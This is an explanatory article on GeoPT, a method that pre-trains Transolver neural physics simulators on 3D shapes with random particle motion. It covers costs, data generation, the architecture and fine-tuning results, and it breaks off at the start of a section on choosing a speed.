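# GeoPT: pre-training AI models for physics simulation on 3D shapes and random motion

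## What GeoPT is and why simulation data is scarce

GeoPT is a method for training neural networks to predict how air, water or an impact acts on a solid object, such as how hard the wind presses on each part of a car. These networks normally learn from computer simulations, and a single accurate simulation can take a cluster of computers days to run. GeoPT first trains the network on data that takes much less computing to produce. This data consists of thousands of ordinary 3D models of cars, aircraft and boats, with imaginary particles that fly past them in random directions and stick where they hit. The network learns to predict the distance and direction from each moving particle to the object's surface. It then trains on real simulations, and needs 20 to 60 percent fewer of them, depending on the task, to match a network that skipped the first round, according to *GeoPT*, the paper that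 introduced the method (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

Haixu Wu, a postdoctoral researcher, and Minghao Guo, a PhD student, share first authorship. Both work at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, as do Zongyi Li, Zhiyang Dou, Kaiming He (who also holds a post at Google DeepMind) and the senior author, Wojciech Matusik. The remaining author, Mingsheng Long, is at Tsinghua University, where he supervised Wu's doctorate. In 2024, Wu and Long published Transolver, the network that GeoPT pre-trains.

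The team posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 23 February 2026. According to the slides of a talk by Wu (2026), *From the Transolver Family to GeoPT*, it won the best paper award in late April at the *2nd Workshop on Foundation Models for Science* in Rio de Janeiro, part of the large machine-learning conference ICLR. The team presented the full paper in July at ICML, another large machine-learning conference, in Seoul. On 10 August MIT News covered the work for a general audience in *With a feel for physics*. The article quotes Fei Sha, a Meta researcher not involved in the project, as saying that the field is ready to build "physics foundation models, now and fast". A foundation model is a large pre-trained network that serves many different tasks. In the paper, Wu and colleagues more modestly call GeoPT a step toward such a model. Anyone can try the pre-trained networks, which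 are hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

### Computing the air pressure on a car

When a car drives on a motorway at 140 kilometres an hour, air presses against its nose, then speeds up over the edges of the roof, where the pressure drops. These pressure forces and friction add up to drag, which determines much of the car's fuel consumption or, if it is electric, its range. Designers want to know the pressure everywhere on the body before the car is built. They have used wind tunnels since the 1960s and computer simulations routinely since the 1990s, according to *DrivAerML* (Ashton, Fliessbach and colleagues, 2024), which describes a public collection of 500 car simulations under the same conditions.

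The computer method is called computational fluid dynamics, or CFD. It uses a numerical solver, a program that computes a physical field, here air pressure and velocity, by solving the governing equations point by point. For air these are the Navier–Stokes equations, which express the conservation of mass and momentum. They hold at every point in space, but no computer can handle infinitely many points, so engineers first divide the air around the car into small cells. The cells form a mesh, and each location where the solver computes a value is a mesh point. In the solver's calculation, air that leaves one cell must enter a neighbouring one, and the momentum in each cell changes only through flow, pressure and friction. The solver then moves forward a fraction of a millisecond and repeats the calculation.

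Eddies constantly break away from a moving car's rear and mirrors, and the pressure at any point behind it fluctuates. For drag, the average over a few seconds matters, so Ashton and colleagues published time-averaged fields. A steady-state simulation in this sense gives one pressure and one velocity per mesh point, with no variation over time. Wu and colleagues focus on this setting because so much industrial design work relies on it.

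A neural simulator skips the balancing. It is a neural network that takes the shape of the car and the wind as input and predicts the solver's result within seconds. Ansys and Altair, two makers of engineering software, already sell neural simulators to industry as SimAI and PhysicsAI. The network learns from labelled simulations, each of which is a completed solver run with the shape and the wind as input and the computed field as the target output. Training from scratch means starting from random weights and learning from labelled simulations alone. Pre-training is a first round of training on plentiful data that is easy to obtain, and fine-tuning is a second round on labelled simulations of the task of interest. GeoPT changes the pre-training but not the principle of fine-tuning.

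### The learning problem

Let G stand for the geometry (the car's surface), S for the conditions (the speed and direction of the oncoming air) and x for a position on the car or in the air around it. The solver produces a field u, so that u(x) is the pressure or velocity at x. The neural simulator is a function F that takes x, G and S and returns an estimate of u(x). Training adjusts the weights of F so as to make the average squared error as small as possible:

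L = E[ ‖F(x; G, S) − u(x)‖² ]

Here E is the average over the mesh points of all labelled simulations in the training set. The bars denote the length of the difference, since u(x) can have several components, as a velocity does.

This formula doesn't include the Navier–Stokes equations, so the network learns about air only from the values u(x) that a solver computed beforehand. Ashton and colleagues contrast this data-driven approach with a physics-driven one, in which the training loss includes the governing equation and penalises the network for violating it. GeoPT is data-driven, and neither of its two training rounds contains an equation for air, water or steel. The trade magazine Scientific Computing World, in *MIT researchers develop AI models that learn physics more efficiently*, wrote that the new model can use knowledge of the governing physics to constrain its predictions, but that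 description fits the physics-driven approach. Pre-training seeks good starting weights from a set of shapes G, without any u, so that the later minimisation of L is faster and needs fewer labelled simulations.

To score a finished network, Wu and colleagues mostly use the relative L2 error. It divides the size of the prediction error by the size of the true field:

relative L2 error = √( Σ ‖F(x; G, S) − u(x)‖² ) / √( Σ ‖u(x)‖² )

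with both sums running over the mesh points of one test case. A made-up car with only two mesh points shows the arithmetic. Suppose the true pressure, measured relative to still air, is 600 pascals at the nose and −800 at the edge of the roof, while the network predicts 660 and −720. The errors are 60 and 80, and their combined size is √(60² + 80²) = 100. The true field has size √(600² + 800²) = 1,000. The relative L2 error is therefore 0.10, or 10 percent. (In fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues in fact minimise this ratio, although they state the learning problem with the plain squared error. The ratio stops cases with strong pressures from dominating the training.)

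A 10 percent error in the field can produce a smaller error in the drag, because drag is a sum over the whole body and local errors of opposite sign partly cancel. For Transolver++, a successor of Transolver, Wu gives a field error of 11 percent on cars and a drag error of only 3.6 percent. This cancellation helps someone who needs only the total drag, but it is less useful to someone deciding where to reshape a mirror.

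### What one simulation costs

Every term in the training loss needs a value of u(x), and computing those values for an accurate car simulation takes a lot of processor time. Ashton and colleagues ran a typical DrivAerML case for about 40 hours on 1,536 processor cores, which is 61,440 core-hours, or seven years on a single core. Wu and colleagues quote the same figure, rounded to 6.1 × 10⁴ CPU-hours, as their main evidence that the need for labelled simulations limits progress in the field.

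Simulating the airflow around a car takes a lot of computation because the eddies are so small. A car is metres long, but the air right at its surface moves in layers of a few millimetres, so the mesh has to be very fine there. In DrivAerML, the first layer of cells is 0.75 millimetres thick, and the whole mesh has about 160 million cells. Small cells require small time steps, typically tenths of a millisecond, but a reliable average requires several seconds of flow, so the solver has to update the mesh many thousands of times. Ashton and colleagues ran each simulation until the start-up disturbance had passed and the average drag coefficient was known to within 0.0015.

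Simulating all 500 cars took about 31 million core-hours. The team chose 500 partly because of its computing budget, and the public release contains 484 cases and fills about 22 terabytes, according to AWS Labs' *DrivAerML Dataset*. The collection still covers only a small part of what a car maker might want to know. The team made every car by varying the shape of one saloon design along 16 parameters. The wheels stand still, the wind always comes from straight ahead, and its speed never changes. A network cannot learn the effect of a crosswind from these data, and simulating each car under five wind directions instead of one would take five times as much computing time.

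Neural simulators can be much less accurate when they have few training examples. When Wu and colleagues trained Transolver from scratch on DrivAerML cars, its relative L2 error was 0.206 with 20 cars and 0.093 with 100. Simulating the additional 80 cars took nearly five million core-hours. The tests in the GeoPT paper use about 100 training simulations per task to imitate industrial practice.

DrivAerML's 61,000 core-hours are high for car simulation. Computing time depends mostly on how the solver treats turbulence. The faster option, RANS (Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes), computes the average flow directly and replaces the eddies with a statistical model. Such a run takes a few hours, and another public collection, DrivAerNet, offers 4,000 cars computed this way on coarser meshes. But RANS becomes unreliable where the flow detaches from the body in large eddies, as it does behind a car.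 DrivAerML therefore uses a hybrid method, with RANS close to the surface and an explicit calculation of the larger eddies where the flow has detached. Wu and colleagues mistakenly list DrivAerML among RANS simulations. Both its makers and *A Benchmarking Framework for AI models in Automotive Aerodynamics* (2025) describe it as a hybrid, and this difference explains much of the computing time. In his slides, Wu also presents the 61,000 hours as typical of simulation data, next to the names of several collections, though the figure comes from DrivAerML alone.

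*Machine Learning for Road Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Ananthan, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each high-fidelity simulation costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. *DrivAerStar* (Qiu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that each round of a design takes weeks of computation. An engineering firm can pay for a few dozen of these simulations, but not for a million. A million examples is a modest number for image or language models, whose makers collect their training data from the web.

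A solver starts afresh with every new design, whereas a neural simulator requires nearly all of its computation beforehand, to produce the labelled simulations it trains on. If a firm has to simulate 100 cars to train the network, it saves computation only if it then uses the network on many more than 100 designs. Wu acknowledges in his slides that numerical solvers can be very good on problems with millions of mesh points, and cites one that advances a flow on 16 million points in about 41 milliseconds per step. He thinks neural simulators have the advantage on meshes of a hundred million points and when one network handles many tasks at once. Labelled simulations also require the most computation in those cases, so needing even 20 percent fewer of them would be worthwhile.

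### Shapes are plentiful

Each labelled simulation pairs a geometry G with a field u. The field takes a lot of computation to produce, but the geometry is easy to obtain because it is only a 3D model, and artists, engineers and hobbyists have been making those for decades. ShapeNet, a public repository, holds about 50,000 models in 55 categories, from cars and aircraft to furniture. Objaverse offers more, and some programs can generate new models on demand. By comparison, DrivAerML is considered a large simulation dataset with 484 cars.

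A 3D model of a car, however, records where the surface is but not how air moves around it, and the field that a neural simulator has to predict depends on both. Pre-training on static shapes alone is poor preparation, and on DrivAerML it left the final network worse than training from scratch, an outcome known as negative transfer. GeoPT therefore adds its own motion, the straight-flying particles, which Wu and colleagues call synthetic dynamics. One such training example takes about 0.2 seconds on 80 cores, or 16 core-seconds, while a DrivAerML run takes more than 200 million core-seconds, over ten million times as much. But a particle that flies in a straight line and sticks to a car door carries far less information about aerodynamics than a solver's pressure field does, so the method depends on whether a great many such examples can still prepare a network for simulation data.

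## Building training data from shapes and random motion

To make one GeoPT training example, a program places tens of thousands of particles around a 3D model, each moving in a straight line. At three moments, it records where the nearest point on the surface is relative to each particle, and the network learns to predict these positions. The program works only with straight lines and triangles and doesn't simulate air or pressure, so it can compute the positions quickly and, apart from rounding, exactly.

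This approach is self-supervised because the target comes from the input data rather than from a person or, in this case, a solver. Wu and colleagues call their version "lifted" pre-training because it adds dimensions to the problem: a static shape needs only three coordinates for each position, and the velocity adds three more.

### Placing the shape and the particles

The shapes come from ShapeNet, whose models differ in size and sometimes face different ways. The program turns each model to face the negative x direction, centres it, sets its lowest point at height zero and scales it to a length of 5. One unit therefore represents a metre for a five-metre car and 14 metres for a 70-metre airliner. Because all the models face the same way, air meeting a car head-on would always flow in the positive x direction.

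Next, the program draws random positions in a box around the object. For cars, the box is 7.2 units long, 3 wide and 2.5 high. Lengthwise, the car extends from −2.5 to 2.5 and the box from −3.0 to 4.2, which leaves half a unit in front of the nose and 1.7 units behind the tail, where a moving car would leave its wake. The box for cars ends at ground level, while the box for boats extends one unit below height zero. The box for aircraft is 5.6 units wide, which leaves room for the wings.

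The program discards positions inside the object and keeps 32,768 outside it. It then adds 4,096 on the surface, for a total of 36,864. If the outside positions are spread evenly through the box around a five-metre car, neighbouring ones are 11 to 12 centimetres apart. That is far too sparse to resolve the thin layers of air at the surface, which the DrivAerML mesh does resolve, but the positions cover the overall shape and the space around it.

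A position is clearly inside or outside an object only if the object has a closed surface, and many 3D models made for computer graphics have gaps. When Li and Xiao (2026) re-implemented GeoPT's data generation in *SimpFlow* to compare it with their own method, they first rebuilt each ShapeNet model as a closed surface.

Each particle then receives its own velocity v, an arrow with three components that the program draws at random from a ball of radius 2. Time runs in steps, so a particle with a speed of 2 covers two units, or 40 percent of the object's length, in a single step. Every point in the ball is equally likely. Since most of a ball's volume lies near its edge, there are more fast particles than slow ones:

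probability of a speed below s = (s/2)³

Only one particle in eight moves less than one unit per step, and the average speed is 1.5.

Neighbouring particles have unrelated velocities. In a real wind, two parcels of air a few centimetres apart usually move at nearly the same velocity, but in the synthetic dynamics one particle may fly backwards at full speed while its neighbour hardly moves. The particles also pass through one another without effect.

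The program samples positions once per shape but velocities 100 times, so each position appears in the data with 100 different velocities and usually with many different answers.

### Moving until contact

As a formula, a particle's motion is

x_{t+1} = x_t + v · 1_G(x_t)

where x_t is the particle's position after t steps, v is its constant velocity and G is the object's surface. The symbol 1_G(x_t) is a switch. It equals 1 while the particle is in free flight, so that the particle advances by v, and 0 once the particle has touched the surface, so that it no longer moves. MIT News describes the particles as tiny spheres, but in the program they are points without any size.

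With the formula alone, a particle half a unit from a car door and flying towards it at a speed of 2 would land one and a half units beyond the door's surface, with no recorded position on the surface itself. The program therefore also checks the path between the two positions, using ray–triangle intersection, a standard calculation in computer graphics for finding which object a ray of light hits.

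The surface of a 3D model consists of flat triangles. Let a be one corner of a triangle and n an arrow perpendicular to it. The particle's line of flight from x₀ crosses the plane of this triangle after

s = n · (a − x₀) / (n · v)

steps, where the dot between two arrows stands for their scalar product. A negative s means that the plane lies behind the particle. If s is positive, the program still has to check whether the crossing point lies within the triangle's three edges or only elsewhere on the same plane. The smallest s that passes both checks is the time of contact, T. The particle's position at any moment is then

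x_t = x₀ + min(t, T) · v

with T infinite for a particle that never hits anything.

This second formula gives the same motion as the first, with the stop in the right place. It also shows why generating the data takes so little computing. In principle, one search for T determines a particle's whole path, and the program can compute all moments, particles and shapes in parallel. A fluid solver has to compute its time steps in order, because the air in each cell depends on what the neighbouring cells contained a moment earlier.

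Finding T by testing every particle against every triangle would still be slow, taking 3.7 billion tests per motion for a shape with 100,000 triangles. The team instead uses a software library called FCPW (Fastest Closest Points in the West), which sorts the triangles into nested boxes. If a particle's path misses a box, the library skips all the triangles inside it. The boxes depend only on the shape, so the program builds them once and reuses them for all 100 motions.

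### The vector distance

At each of the three moments, the program records the vector distance of every particle. This is the arrow from the particle to the nearest point on the object's surface:

h_G(x) = p − x

where p is the point of G that is closest to x. The length of the arrow is the distance to the surface, and its direction is the shortest way there. The arrow does not depend on where the particle is heading. If a particle flies along the side of a car towards a wing mirror, its arrow points sideways at the door until the mirror is closer than the door. The team also tried the signed distance, a single number without a direction, but it generally prepared the network less well.

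The complete target for one particle is the series of its arrows:

h_G(x_{0:τ}) = ( h_G(x₀), h_G(x₁), …, h_G(x_τ) )

The subscript 0:τ means all moments from 0 to τ. GeoPT uses τ = 2, which the team chose after trying values from 0 to 4. The first arrow belongs to the starting position, so what the team calls three steps includes only two moves. Three arrows with three components each make nine numbers per particle, or 331,776 for the whole cloud.

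If the rule of motion is applied literally, the 4,096 particles that start on the surface never move, because they are already in contact with it. All three of their arrows therefore have zero length. These particles mark the position of the surface, and only the other 32,768 have targets that depend on the velocity.

For a particle 1.5 units in front of a large flat wall, the table gives the length of its arrow at each of the three moments for four velocities.

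| Velocity | At the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, towards the wall | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, towards the wall | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, parallel to the wall | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, away from the wall | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

In the first row, the particle is half a unit from the wall after one step. A full second step would take it half a unit beyond the wall, but it makes contact at T = 1.5 and stops there, so its distance is 0. In the third row, the nearest point of the wall moves along with the particle and the arrow never changes.

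Because this wall is flat and endless, only the speed towards it or away from it matters. Near a real object, sideways motion matters too. As a particle flies along a car's roof and past the rear edge, its arrow first points straight down, then tilts back towards the edge. To predict that arrow, the network must account for how far away the roof is and where it ends.

In this example, the particle reaches the wall within two steps only if it approaches at 0.75 units per step or more. This holds for 23 percent of the velocities in a ball of radius 2, so in about 77 of the 100 motions the particle has not reached the wall by the last recording. Many particles, and probably most, never reach the object, although MIT News writes that the spheres moved until they stopped at a certain point on it. Particles that never reach it are still useful as training data because their arrows change as they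 fly past.

### The pre-training loss

The network receives the starting positions, the shape and the velocities, and has to predict all the arrows. Pre-training makes the average squared error of these predictions as small as possible:

L_pre = E[ ‖F(x; G, V) − h_G(x_{0:τ})‖² ]

F is again the network and G the shape. x is now a particle's starting position, and V is the set of all the particles' velocities. The difference is between the nine predicted numbers and the nine correct ones, and E is the average over shapes, starting positions and velocities. More than half of the shapes are cars and only one in seven is a boat, so the team balances the three categories when drawing shapes for training.

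This loss has the same form as the loss for real simulations. The random velocities V replace the real conditions S, such as the wind, and the arrows replace the solver's field u(x). The network therefore takes a shape and a velocity at each point as input in both rounds of training.

The wall example shows why the network needs the velocity. Suppose the training data contain the particle only twice, once with a velocity of 1 towards the wall and once with a velocity of 1 parallel to it. A network that used only the position and the shape would make the same prediction both times. After one step, the correct distances are 0.5 and 1.5, so the best single prediction is 1.0, which is wrong by 0.5 in both cases. After two steps, the correct distances are 0 and 1.5, and the best prediction, 0.75, is wrong by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 0.5² + 0.75² ≈ 0.81 per example. Further training would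 not reduce this error, but a network that also uses the velocity can reduce it to zero.

In shape-only pre-training, each position has a single correct arrow, so the network can learn it without a velocity. GeoPT's first arrow, at t = 0, is this static target, and a particle with zero velocity has the same arrow at all three moments. The synthetic dynamics therefore include the shape-only task as a special case and add two arrows that depend on the motion.

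The target for each particle depends on the shape and on that particle's position and velocity, but not on the other particles. A simple transport equation describes a very large number of these particles and conserves their total number, but unlike in air, the particles exert no pressure on one another.

### The size and cost of the dataset

The team used 7,479 cars, 4,045 aircraft and 1,939 watercraft from the first version of ShapeNet. A corrected second version has cleaner models, but only 9,515 in these three categories. The size of the dataset follows from the number of shapes and motions:

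13,463 shapes × 100 motions = 1,346,300 training examples

These are the 1.3 million samples in the MIT News article. Each sample is a cloud of particles, so the dataset contains about 50 billion particle paths from roughly 500 million starting positions. The dataset takes up about 5 terabytes, or 3.7 megabytes per sample. DrivAerML takes up more than four times as much space with 484 samples, because each has a far finer mesh.

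At 0.2 seconds per example on 80 processor cores, generating the whole dataset takes

1,346,300 × 0.2 seconds ≈ 269,000 seconds ≈ 75 hours

or about three days. Multiplied by 80 cores, it is about 6,000 core-hours. All 1.3 million examples together therefore cost a tenth as much as a single DrivAerML simulation.

Li and Xiao's measurements suggest this estimate is, if anything, too high. They timed their re-implementation on one car, one aircraft and one boat, with 40 motions for each. They used four threads of a server processor and 12,288 particles, a third of the original number. An example took 0.309 seconds on average, ranging from 0.17 seconds for the aircraft to 0.54 for the car. Moving the particles and finding their new distances took almost all of the time. Building the search structures and computing the starting distances took about 1 percent.

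Scaled up to 36,864 particles and to the original mix of cars, aircraft and boats, these timings give about 1,700 thread-hours for the full dataset, less than a third of the team's figure. Part of the gap may come from steps that Li and Xiao did not time, such as preparing the models, choosing the positions and writing the files. Three models are also a small sample, and computing time varies a lot with the shape.

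Wu and colleagues have published two very different figures for how much faster generating this training data is than simulating real physics. In the paper, the speedup is roughly ten million times per example, measured against a DrivAerML simulation. On their project page, they write that they generate training samples 1,000 times faster than physics supervision, but they don't explain the figure.

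At 16 core-seconds per example, a factor of 1,000 would correspond to a simulation of about 4.4 core-hours, which is possible with a coarse mesh and a simple treatment of turbulence. Li and Xiao cite a low-accuracy flow simulation that takes 542 seconds on one graphics processor, about 1,750 times as long as their GeoPT timing, though on different hardware. The team's factors of 1,000 and ten million can therefore both be right, but for different simulations. The factor of ten million applies to some of the most compute-intensive car simulations available.

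For an engineering firm, the computing time per example matters less than the number of simulations that pre-training saves. If a firm needs 80 DrivAerML-type simulations instead of 100, it saves 1.2 million core-hours, about 200 times the computing time needed to generate the synthetic data. If each simulation takes only 4.4 core-hours, the same reduction saves 88 core-hours, and the firm would have to avoid about 1,350 simulations to save as much computing time as the data took to generate. In that case, the data are worth generating only if many users share the pre-trained networks, which are public.

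## The network and its pre-training

To predict the arrow of a particle that flies past the end of a car's roof, the network needs the location of the roof's end, which it can get only from other points in the cloud. GeoPT passes this information between points with Transolver, a variant of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In a transformer, elements exchange information through attention. Each element takes a weighted average over all the others, and the network computes the weights from the elements' contents.

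An ordinary transformer computes an attention weight for every pair of points, which is impractical with tens of thousands of points. *Transolver* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the points into a few dozen tokens and computing attention between those tokens.

### From points to tokens and back

Inside the network, each point i carries a list of numbers f_i, its channels. GeoPT uses 256 channels and M = 32 tokens. A Transolver layer starts by computing M weights for each point:

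(w_i1, …, w_iM) = softmax(P f_i)

P is a learned matrix that turns the channels into M scores. The softmax function makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1, so w_ij is the share of point i that goes to token j. Points with similar channels get similar shares even if they lie far apart, so a car's windscreen and number plate can end up in the same token. Each token is then the weighted average of all the points:

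z_j = Σ_i w_ij f_i / Σ_i w_ij

Next comes attention among the tokens. From each token, the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v, using three learned matrices. The better one token's query matches another's key, the more of the other's value it takes in:

z′ = softmax(q kᵀ / √C) v

where C is the number of channels. Finally, each point receives the updated tokens in the same shares as before:

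f′_i = Σ_j w_ij z′_j

Suppose, for example, that three points have the values 10, 5 and −10 in a single channel, and that there are two tokens, A and B. The points' shares are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 in token A, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in token B. Token A is then (9 + 4 − 3) / 2 = 5, and token B is (1 + 1 − 7) / 1 = −5. If attention changes the tokens to 4 and −6, the first point receives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−6) = 3, and the other two receive 2 and −3.

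The layer adds these results to the points' existing values, and a small network then processes each point separately. The next layer computes new shares and repeats the procedure. Wu and Luo's team also split the channels of their 256-channel version into eight groups, or heads, and each head forms its own 32 tokens.

### What the tokens save

For N points, attention among all of them takes on the order of N²C multiplications. Transolver takes on the order of NMC + M²C. One GeoPT training cloud has 36,864 points, so the number of weights in each head is

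all points: 36,864² ≈ 1.36 billion

32 tokens: 36,864 × 32 + 32² ≈ 1.18 million

or about 1,150 times fewer. With twice as many points, the first number would quadruple, while the second would only double. The total computing time falls by a smaller factor, because the network that processes each point separately takes just as long in both designs.

In the Transolver paper, Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of attention on the flow of a fluid through a porous material. On a graphics processor (GPU) with 40 gigabytes of memory, the ordinary transformer handled 7,225 points but ran out of memory at 10,609, even with a technique that reduces memory use but slows computation. Transolver handled 168,921. The averaging did not reduce accuracy here. The two were equally accurate at 484 points, and at 7,225 points Transolver had a relative L2 error of 0.0059, compared with 0.0081 for the ordinary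 transformer.

Adding tokens lowers the error, but only up to a point. A single token reduces the layer to one global average, and the error on the same problem was then 0.0386. It fell to 0.0063 with 32 tokens and 0.0050 with 256, then rose slightly with 1,024. Replacing the learned tokens with fixed square patches of the material gave an error of 0.0088, so learning the groups improves accuracy.

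### What goes in and what comes out

Li and Xiao's re-implementation, which follows the input format in GeoPT's code, gives the network 11 numbers per point. Three are the position, one is the distance to the surface, and three are the direction to the nearest surface point. The last four are the velocity condition, given as a direction and a size. For a point on the surface, where the distance is zero, the direction perpendicular to the surface replaces the direction to the nearest surface point. A first layer converts the 11 numbers into the network's channels, and in pre-training a last layer converts the channels into the nine numbers of the three arrows.

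The network has no separate input for the shape G, so it must infer the shape from the positions, distances and directions of all the points together. The arrow at the start is easy to predict from these inputs because it is the distance multiplied by the direction. The two later arrows are harder to predict because they depend on parts of the surface that the particle has yet to reach.

Li and Xiao also tested how much the first layer matters, in an early, smaller reproduction with 448 shapes. They fine-tuned the pre-trained network on four tasks with five amounts of data each, and it did better than a network trained from scratch in 19 of the 20 cases. When they replaced only its first layer with a random one, the error rose in all 20 cases, and in 10 of them the network did worse than one trained from scratch. The deeper layers apparently rely on receiving positions and velocities in the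 form they learned in pre-training.

### Three sizes, 200 epochs

Wu and colleagues pre-trained GeoPT in three sizes, which differ only in the number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Shapes per training step | A100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 | 3 million | 8 | 144 |
| Large | 16 | 7 million | 24 | 360 |
| Huge | 32 | 15 million | 20 | 576 |

The three runs would take 6, 15 and 24 days on a single A100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia. The team considers 15 million parameters substantial for a neural simulator, though even the huge model is far smaller than language models, which have billions. The larger versions are somewhat more accurate after fine-tuning. All three models are under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use.

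Each run lasts 200 epochs. Normally an epoch is one pass through all the training data, but here it is one pass through the shapes, and for each shape the program picks one of its 100 motions at random. The network therefore processes

13,463 shapes × 200 epochs ≈ 2.7 million clouds

and each of the 1.3 million stored examples comes up twice on average. Because the choice is random, some never come up. The chance that 200 draws all miss a particular motion is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent, so about one stored example in eight goes unused. (These are averages over all shapes. Since the team balances the three categories, a boat probably comes up more often than a car.)

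The training step size rose during the first 10 epochs and then declined along a cosine curve. The team kept 300 shapes aside to check that the network was not just memorising its examples. On these shapes, the prediction error was unstable during the first epochs and then fell smoothly for all three network sizes.

An independent pre-training run of GeoPT took longer. *Geometry Meets Physics* (2026), by researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the University of Stuttgart, reports about 10 days, with 12 hours per epoch. In the original, an epoch of the base model works out to 43 GPU-minutes, so the two teams probably count epochs differently. The Munich and Stuttgart researchers did the run to compare GeoPT with their own method, which pre-trains on random assemblies of cubes, spheres and tetrahedra and takes four hours on one A100. Their method generates the shapes during training,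 so it doesn't need to store any data.

### Meshes of 160 million points

A GeoPT training cloud has fewer than 37,000 points, but a DrivAerML simulation has about 160 million. Transolver's formulas work for any number of points because the learned matrices apply to one point or one token at a time, but memory limits how many points it can process. With 256 channels and four bytes per number, one copy of the channels for 160 million points takes 164 gigabytes, four times the memory of one of the team's 40-gigabyte GPUs, and training requires many such copies. *Transolver-3* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit of the original Transolver at about 700,000 cells.

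In fine-tuning, the GeoPT team therefore splits each mesh into subsets of 50,000 to 100,000 points and trains the network on these. To predict a new case, the network processes the whole mesh at once if it fits. This was slightly more accurate than predicting the subsets separately and joining the results. It works for all the benchmarks except DrivAerML, since their meshes have at most about a million points. For DrivAerML, the team divides the points around the car into 400 subsets and the points on its surface into 20. The network then processes the 400 subsets one after another, each together with one of the surface subsets.

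Each of the 400 subsets has about 400,000 points. The team describes the training subsets as downsampled geometries, which suggests that each subset covers the whole car thinly rather than a single part, such as the left mirror. If so, downsampling should barely change the tokens, because each token is an average over many points. If 400,000 random points are spread evenly over 32 tokens, each token averages 12,500 of them, and its sampling error is about 1/√12,500, or 0.9 percent of the variation among the points. The surface subset is included so that the network receives the car itself as an input.

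Zhou and colleagues remove even this sampling error in Transolver-3. Both sums in the formula for a token run over the points, so a program can add them up piece by piece and obtain exactly the tokens of the full mesh. Transolver-3 stores these tokens and uses them to compute the prediction for each point, again in pieces. It also applies some of the learned matrices to the few tokens instead of the many points, which gives the same result with less memory, and it avoids storing all the shares w_ij at once. Together, these steps raise the limit to about 2.9 million cells on one GPU. Wu and Long worked on both Transolver-3 and GeoPT, but the published GeoPT models use the original Transolver.

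### Pre-training other networks

The pre-training loss does not refer to tokens, so in principle any network that accepts a cloud of points can learn from the same data. Wu and colleagues tried two other transformers, the Galerkin Transformer and GNOT. Both let the points interact directly, without grouping them into tokens, and use a form of attention that saves computation by not calculating a weight for every pair of points. The table gives the relative L2 error after fine-tuning on all the training simulations for each task, with the original Transolver for comparison.

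| Task | Galerkin, from scratch | Galerkin, with GeoPT | GNOT, from scratch | GNOT, with GeoPT | Transolver, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (DrivAerML) | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.152 | 0.116 | 0.093 |
| Airliner (NASA-CRM) | 0.109 | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| Aircraft (AirCraft) | 0.136 | 0.099 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.110 |
| Ship hulls (DTCHull) | 0.210 | 0.156 | 0.211 | 0.180 | 0.181 |
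| Car crash (Car-Crash) | 0.208 | 0.182 | 0.400 | 0.219 | 0.198 |

Pre-training lowered the error in all ten comparisons. The pre-trained Galerkin Transformer, a design from 2021, beat Transolver trained from scratch on all five tasks, so pre-training mattered more than the choice of network on these benchmarks. The largest improvement, GNOT's on the crash task, is the least convincing because GNOT may have trained badly there. Its error of 0.400 is about twice that of the other two networks.

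The results in *Geometry Meets Physics* are more mixed. The paper pre-trained Transolver++, the successor of Transolver, with its own version of GeoPT and fine-tuned it on cars, aircraft and crashes with 16 to 128 simulations. GeoPT reduced the error in 10 of the 12 cases, and helped most when data were scarce. With 16 simulations, the error fell from 0.685 to 0.520 on DrivAerML and from 0.603 to 0.308 on aircraft. But with 128 simulations, the error was higher with GeoPT than with training from scratch on two of the three tasks, rising from 0.180 to 0.218 on DrivAerML and from 0.328 to 0.388 on crashes. In the original tests, GeoPT still clearly outperformed training from scratch with 100 cars.

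One possible cause is the replacement of the first layer. The Munich and Stuttgart researchers replaced the first and last layers of every pre-trained network before fine-tuning, and a new first layer caused the damage in Li and Xiao's experiment. The Munich and Stuttgart pre-training method went through the same replacement and still did slightly better than training from scratch at 128 simulations. But that method uses no velocities, whereas everything GeoPT learns about motion depends on velocities that enter through the first layer. Each of these errors is also an average over only 16 test cases, so the experiment does not settle whether GeoPT stops helping Transolver++ once there are enough simulations.

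## Adapting the pre-trained model to a real simulation

After pre-training, GeoPT can predict how far imaginary particles will be from a surface, which is of no direct use to an engineer. Fine-tuning turns it into a neural simulator for one kind of task, such as the airflow around cars, by minimising the loss

L_fine = E[ ‖F(x; G, V_S) − u(x)‖² ]

The solver's field u(x) replaces the arrows as the target, and the velocity condition V_S replaces the random velocities V. V_S contains one velocity for each point, which Wu and colleagues derive from the simulation's settings S, such as wind speed and direction.

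The last layer also has to change, because it produces nine numbers per particle in pre-training and a car simulation needs only four, one for the pressure and three for the air velocity. When Li and Xiao fine-tuned their version of GeoPT, they gave it a new last layer with random weights and kept the pre-trained first layer.

### Encoding wind, water and impact

For cars and aircraft, every point has the same velocity, whose direction is that of the oncoming air and whose size represents the air's speed. Aircraft simulations also vary the angle of attack (how far the nose tilts above the oncoming air) and the sideslip (how far it turns to one side). The network doesn't receive these angles as separate numbers because the velocity's direction already includes both.

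A ship moves through two fluids, so points in the water and points in the air have different velocities. In the team's ship simulations, the water flows past the hull at the equivalent of about 12 metres per second, and the air is still at the start. The velocity condition therefore also distinguishes points below the waterline from points above it. Li and Xiao use the last of the four velocity numbers to mark which fluid a point is in for ships and to represent the flight speed for aircraft.

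A crash involves no flow, so the velocity points in the direction of the impact. It is largest at the point of collision and decreases linearly with distance, to imitate how a force weakens as it spreads through the body of the car. The relative L2 error was 0.1977 for a network trained from scratch, 0.1783 for GeoPT with the same speed everywhere, and 0.1772 for GeoPT with the linear decrease. The decrease therefore accounts for only about a twentieth of GeoPT's improvement on crashes.

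### Choosing a speed

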